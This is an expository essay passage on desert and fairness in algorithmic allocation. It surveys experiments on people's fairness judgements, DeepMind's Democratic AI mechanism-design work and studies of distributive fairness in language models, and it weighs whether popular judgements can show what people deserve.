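Pokharel and colleagues then add a small advantage for whichever group is ahead. Its members who miss out on college get an extra chance, ε, of being qualified anyway, perhaps because they know more people who can help them. Now the groups no longer become equal. With the same values for α and p, and no other chance of staying qualified without college, an ε of just 0.03 leads to about 35% of the leading group being qualified and about 20% of the other. Above a threshold of

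ε = 2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α),

which is 0.15 here, the trailing group eventually has no qualified members and gets no places at all. The groups began identical, and luck decided which one pulled ahead.

The college never made an unfair decision, so a reward function that scored each round of admissions by whether the most deserving applicants got in would give it the highest score every time. A desertist like Mulligan could reply that the extra help for one group violates equal opportunity, and that society should offer the same help to the other group instead of changing whom the college admits. That would remove the source of the lasting gap in the model. But the admissions system's designers would notice the problem only if they measured how qualified each group was over time, as well as whether each decision was deserved.

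The model is deliberately simple, though its main results also held in simulations where ability varied continuously. Nobody in it chooses how hard to study or tries to cheat, so it doesn't show how applicants would respond to a different admissions rule.

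## Learning desert from people's judgements

A college or firm that wants to reward desert still has to find out what people deserve and choose the weights in its reward function. Developers could describe many cases to the public, collect judgements about who deserves what, and train a model to predict those judgements. Mulligan already relies on such evidence when he treats shared intuitions as a guide to justice. Whether the method would work depends on how far people agree and whether their agreement is a sign that they are right.

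### Merit and luck

In 2007, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues ran an experiment to test which inequalities students consider fair. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Each student chose how much to invest, and the researchers set a rate of return that the student couldn't control. The students in each pair then learned each other's investment and rate, and each proposed a division of their combined total. Suppose Tom invests £20, which doubles to £40, and Priya invests £10, which grows to £50.

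| View | Tom | Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian: neither choice nor luck justifies a difference | £45 | £45 |
| Meritocratic: choices justify a difference, luck doesn't | £60 | £30 |
| Libertarian: both do | £40 | £50 |

A substantial share of the students held each view. But they were dividing money between themselves and someone else, so the researchers had to separate fairness from self-interest statistically.

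Later experiments use spectators who have nothing to gain. Two workers complete an online task, and one gets $6 while the other gets nothing. For some pairs a lottery picks the winner, and for others the more productive worker wins. The spectator can leave the result alone or redistribute the money. The researchers score the final split from 0, when the workers get equal amounts, to 1, when one gets everything. Almås and colleagues report that Americans left about 0.20 more inequality when productivity decided the winner than when luck did, and Norwegians left about 0.15 more.

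*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, spectators left an average inequality of 0.366 when luck decided the winner and 0.678 when productivity did. When luck decided but half of any money taken from the winner was lost, inequality rose only to 0.417, so people cared much more about the source of an inequality than about the cost of reducing it.

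Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers can't tell whether any particular person is a meritocrat. Instead, they work out the share of each type by comparing groups of spectators. About 30% of spectators divided the money equally even when one worker had produced more, which makes them egalitarians. Just under 20% let a lottery winner keep more, which makes them libertarians. The remaining half must be meritocrats, who accept inequality from productivity but not from luck.

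These figures partly support Mulligan, since about 70% of people would let the more productive worker earn more. People disagree much more about luck. Meritocrats make up over 60% of people in northern Europe and North America, while in China and parts of East Asia 35–40% accept inequality from luck, and in some African and Latin American countries more than 45% are egalitarians. A model trained on Chinese answers would let the winner of a lottery bonus keep it much more often than one trained on Norwegian answers, which would usually split it. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that Ingvild Almås attributes the acceptance of inequality from luck in China and India to cultural and other factors, and that her team plans to study the role of religion.

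The experiment also doesn't settle what merit is. The more productive worker may have tried harder or may be quicker, so the answers wouldn't help the firm choose between Ruth, who studied longest, and Karim, who scored highest.

### Effort under unequal conditions

Someone's effort can depend on their circumstances. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) tested whether people take this into account, in experiments with about 9,000 Americans. Participants decided how much two workers should be paid for piecework. A lottery had given one worker a rate of $0.50 per task and the other $0.10. In the control condition, the workers chose how much to do before they learned their rates, so both faced the same incentives. In the treatment condition, they knew their rates from the start, and those on the high rate did roughly three times as many tasks.

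Participants did not give the low-rate worker more in the treatment condition than for the same amount of work in the control condition, as they would have if they had made allowances for discouragement. The sample was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points of the total pay.

Participants knew about the effect of the rates and even slightly overestimated it. Reminding them of it just before they decided made no difference. But many changed their decisions once they knew what their own low-rate worker would have done at the high rate. Suppose the high-rate worker completes 30 tasks and the low-rate worker 10, so that they earn $15 and $1. Someone who rewards actual effort would split the $16 into $12 and $4. If she learned that the low-rate worker would also have done 30 tasks at the high rate, she might give each of them $8. Andre estimates that 28% of participants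 reason in this way, 40% reward actual effort regardless, 16% never redistribute and 15% always want equal pay.

Andre found the same pattern in more realistic stories. One described a Black employee who doesn't work hard for a promotion because discrimination gives him no chance of getting it. Most participants (81%) thought his circumstances were unfair, but 96% thought the unequal outcome was fair.

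A model trained on such judgements would count a lack of effort against people whom discrimination had discouraged from trying. Roemer, who compares people's efforts only within the same circumstances, would call this a mistake, but Miller might not. The answers can't show which philosopher is right. The answers of the 28% also depend heavily on what they know about the worker. A developer could give them the missing facts in every case, but nobody has those facts about real applicants.

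### Letting players vote on the rule

Spectators judge a single case, whereas people who live under a rule can also change their behaviour in response to it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) took this into account in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, when they trained a system to divide money in a way that people would vote for.

In each round of the game, four players receive coins. One player always gets 10, and the other three each get the same amount, which is 10 or less. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60%, and keeps the rest. A rule then divides the fund among the players. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of his 10 coins and the other three each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and three human-designed rules would divide it as follows.

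| Rule | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian: 1.6 times one's own contribution | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

All three rules have drawbacks. With equal shares, players learn to contribute less and rely on what the others contribute. The libertarian rule encourages contributions but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player loses money by contributing, and in the experiments richer players contributed less when the others were poorer.

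The researchers developed their own rule in four steps:

1. They recorded people playing under various rules and trained neural networks to imitate how much people contribute.
2. They gave these virtual players votes. The probability of voting for rule A over rule B is 1/(1 + exp(−1.4(RA − RB))), where R is the player's total payout under a rule, divided by the coins the player gets each round.
3. They trained another network to divide the fund. It sees how many coins each player received and contributed, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to win as many virtual votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other hand-designed rules in a simulated tournament.
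4. They had new groups of people play ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, and then vote for the one they wanted to play again. The researchers used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeated the process.

The learned rule beat every rival overall.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
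| Rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The referees were former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. The learned rule's closest contest was with the liberal egalitarian rule. When the starting amounts were most unequal, the learned rule won only 47.4% of the votes, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

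The learned rule mostly rewards what people contribute relative to their means, so two coins from someone who has four count for about as much as five from someone who has ten. But it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of what they have, which makes it harsher on free riders than the liberal egalitarian rule. Andre's participants, by contrast, made no allowance for people's circumstances. This may be because a player with four coins can't contribute ten, whereas a worker on a low rate could have done more tasks.

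Koster and colleagues found in pilot studies that votes depended most on how much the voters themselves had received, relative to their starting coins. A vote for a rule is therefore mainly evidence that the voter did well under it, not that the voter thinks people deserve rewards for contributing what they can afford. The formula for virtual votes also favours poorer players. One more coin sways an undecided player who has two coins five times as much as one who has ten, and the poorer players outnumber the richer one. The human votes do confirm that the rule is popular, but the game doesn't involve talent or skill, so the votes provide little evidence about what people deserve at work.

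Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting could also hurt minorities. The rule trained on self-interested players paid mainly the poorer majority, and it failed because the richer player stopped contributing. People too ill to contribute to a real fund could not protect themselves by withholding contributions, as that player did. The researchers suggest building safeguards for minorities into the training objective.

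### Later versions

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner to maximise the total that players took home instead of votes. The planner handed out units from a common pool, players decided how many to return, and the returned units grew by 40%. For comparison, a proportional rule gave players units in proportion to what they had just returned, so anyone who returned nothing even once was permanently excluded. No group under this rule finished 40 rounds with all four players still taking part. The trained planner usually excluded such players for only one to five rounds and then made them a more generous offer. It produced a surplus about 150% greater than the proportional rule did, and the surplus was shared more equally.

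The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner. It gives player i

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (i's share of what players last returned),

where R is the size of the pool, up to 200, and w is (R/200)²². When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. At 180 units w is only about 0.1, so the rule pays almost entirely by contribution. A retrained planner earned more for the group than this rule, but players preferred the simple rule and considered it fairer. They had also received a clear explanation of it, while the instructions for the planner described only its aim, so the explanation may account for some of the preference.

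A third approach does without even the hand-designed rivals. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that begins by dividing the money at random, collects votes, retrains and tries again. After about seven cycles, it was more popular than strong rules that people had devised. Researchers using this method don't need a theory of fairness, but they still decide whose votes to collect and how to count them.

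Who votes can depend on what voting costs. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026), groups of five played a similar game for 25 rounds and voted on how to divide the proceeds. Each player got 10 units a round, and voting cost nothing in some groups and 1 or 3 units in others. The main finding was that these costs narrowed democratic cooperation. A public body that learned from votes would face the same difficulty if people with little time or money stayed away.

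### Desert in language models

Language models offer another way to learn from judgements, because they can handle cases described in ordinary words. *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing what models know about morality. One of its tasks uses claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z", which is almost exactly the philosophers' standard formula. Crowdworkers wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable versions of each claim, with small differences in wording. For instance, a customer might deserve a refund because her kettle arrived broken, but not because it arrived on a Tuesday. The model has to label each version as reasonable or unreasonable.

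"Reasonable" here means that an impartial observer could see why an ordinary person would make the claim. Both "Ruth deserves the interview because she studied for 900 hours" and "Karim deserves the interview because he scored 88%" meet this low standard, so a model could label both correctly without helping the firm decide whom to invite. The researchers also discarded examples on which other workers disagreed, which makes for a clean test of common knowledge but leaves out the disputes that a theory of desert is supposed to settle. Their data came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues also count claims about entitlement as claims about desert, although they acknowledge that the two differ.

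To explain desert to computer scientists, they compare it with credit assignment, the problem of working out which of a system's earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. They cite Mill's suggestion that someone should deserve a reward if giving it encourages good behaviour. The comparison helps up to a point, since both involve tracing a result back to what someone did. But a chess program can rightly give credit to a move that won only because the opponent blundered, whereas many people would deny that a lucky player deserved to win. And if desert depended only on what encourages good behaviour, it would face the objection Carritt raised with his case of hanging an innocent man.

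Labelling claims is also easier than dividing things. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models from 2024 division problems that people had answered in a 2007 study. They asked each model for the fairest solution to each problem 100 times. They illustrate the choices with a case in which one person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25.

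| Division | First person's total | Second person's total |
|---|---|---|
| Most equal, with one item thrown away | 35 | 35 |
| Best for whoever does worst | 45 | 65 |
| Largest combined total | 80 | 40 |

People often prefer the most equal division, but the models rarely proposed it unless it had another advantage, such as leaving nobody envious. Yet when the researchers listed the possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the equal one. A model's apparent view of fairness could therefore depend on whether it had to work out a division or pick one. Instructing the models to care about a particular idea of fairness did not reliably make them follow it. Making the model one of the recipients in the prompt also changed its answers, though the same change made no significant difference to people's.

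Newer models may be better at working out how to divide the items. But these problems do not include how hard anyone worked or how much they needed the items, so even perfect agreement with people would not show that a model understood desert.

### Who is judging, and about what

Asking people directly is also complicated, because they apply different standards to different services. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, had 747 people choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for various services. Participants took a candidate's upbringing into account for affordable housing but not for Covid medication. They were more likely to choose old people than young ones for palliative care, but less likely to choose them for life-saving resources. Democrats gave more weight to upbringing than other respondents did, and they favoured other Democrats.

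The wording of the question made less difference, and only when the stakes were low, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to use surveys. Participants almost always ignored race when the description mentioned it, but Hannan and colleagues found that bias still entered indirectly, through the criminal justice system. If people count a criminal record against a candidate, a model trained on their choices will inherit any racial bias in arrests, as a parole board's count of past offences would.

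People also judge the algorithms themselves. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 people about systems that recommend applicants for interviews or defendants for bail. Some participants read about a "fair" algorithm that treats similar people alike whatever their group. Others read about one that favours historically privileged groups, or an "affirmative" one that favours groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

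People of all political views and backgrounds approved of the fair algorithm and condemned the discriminatory one, which favoured the privileged, but they disagreed about the affirmative one. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the fair algorithm, and conservatives rated it as badly as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, racial minorities approved of it and members of the dominant group didn't. Lima and colleagues trace the dispute partly to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had been systematically unjust did not change their opinions of the affirmative algorithm.

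Zhang and colleagues assume that race makes no difference to what equally qualified people deserve, and this seems to have wide support. But if an institution asked the public to choose κ, the amount of extra support for a disadvantaged group, liberals and conservatives would give different answers. Few people on either side would believe the average was right.

### From "judged deserved" to "deserved"

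Even if everyone agreed that someone deserved something, we would still need a reason to conclude that she did deserve it. If majority opinion determined what people deserve, a majority could never be wrong about it. A reformer who said that underpaid workers deserved more would be mistaken until most people agreed with her, yet she is trying to persuade them of something she believes is already true.

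Disagreement between countries creates a similar problem. If Norwegians think a lottery winner should share her bonus and many Chinese people think she may keep it, then either some of them are wrong or what is fair depends on where people live. Mulligan can't easily accept the second option, since he thinks desert doesn't depend on local practices.

Treating judgements as evidence, as Mulligan does, is more plausible. Asking more people then helps to cancel out individual mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone makes. The desert method has the same weakness when recruiters overlook good applicants of every race. One likely shared mistake, which Miller mentions, is that people who want to believe the world is just tend to assume, without enough evidence, that those with higher rewards performed better. If developers showed survey participants each employee's current salary, the participants'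 judgements would partly reflect existing pay.

Miller also suspects that the modern idea of desert owes a lot to Protestant societies, where people learned to judge one another's deeds and intentions somewhat as God was supposed to. This is a reason to be cautious about treating Western intuitions as evidence of a universal truth, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

Careful thought doesn't always remove disagreement either. Miller imagines two people who try equally hard to rescue a cat from a tree. The agile one succeeds and the clumsy one fails. The philosopher Jerry Cohen was adamant that the cat's owner should thank them equally. Miller disagreed, though both men had spent decades thinking about justice. A model trained on their answers could learn to predict what each would say, but it couldn't determine who was right.

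### Why acceptance matters anyway

A democrat can reply that a public rule has to be acceptable as well as correct. When a government shares out university places or housing, people who disagree about desert all have to live under the same rule. An official who had the true theory of desert would still need a right to impose it on everyone else. Public opposition can also make a rule unworkable, as when the British government had to abandon the calculated A-level grades.

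This is a good reason to consult people, but a tally of their preferences may not be enough. Tacchetti and colleagues say that social policies gain legitimacy by being transparent, and that training a system on votes is only a limited form of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. Koster and colleagues present Democratic AI as a way to design possible policies, and want elected representatives to decide whether to use them.

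Acceptance doesn't settle what anyone deserves, however. If voters approve an admissions rule, a better applicant who is rejected may have to accept the decision, but she can still argue that the rule is bad. A public body that trained a model on people's judgements would therefore need to publish the resulting rule, give people a way to challenge it, and collect new judgements when opinion changed.
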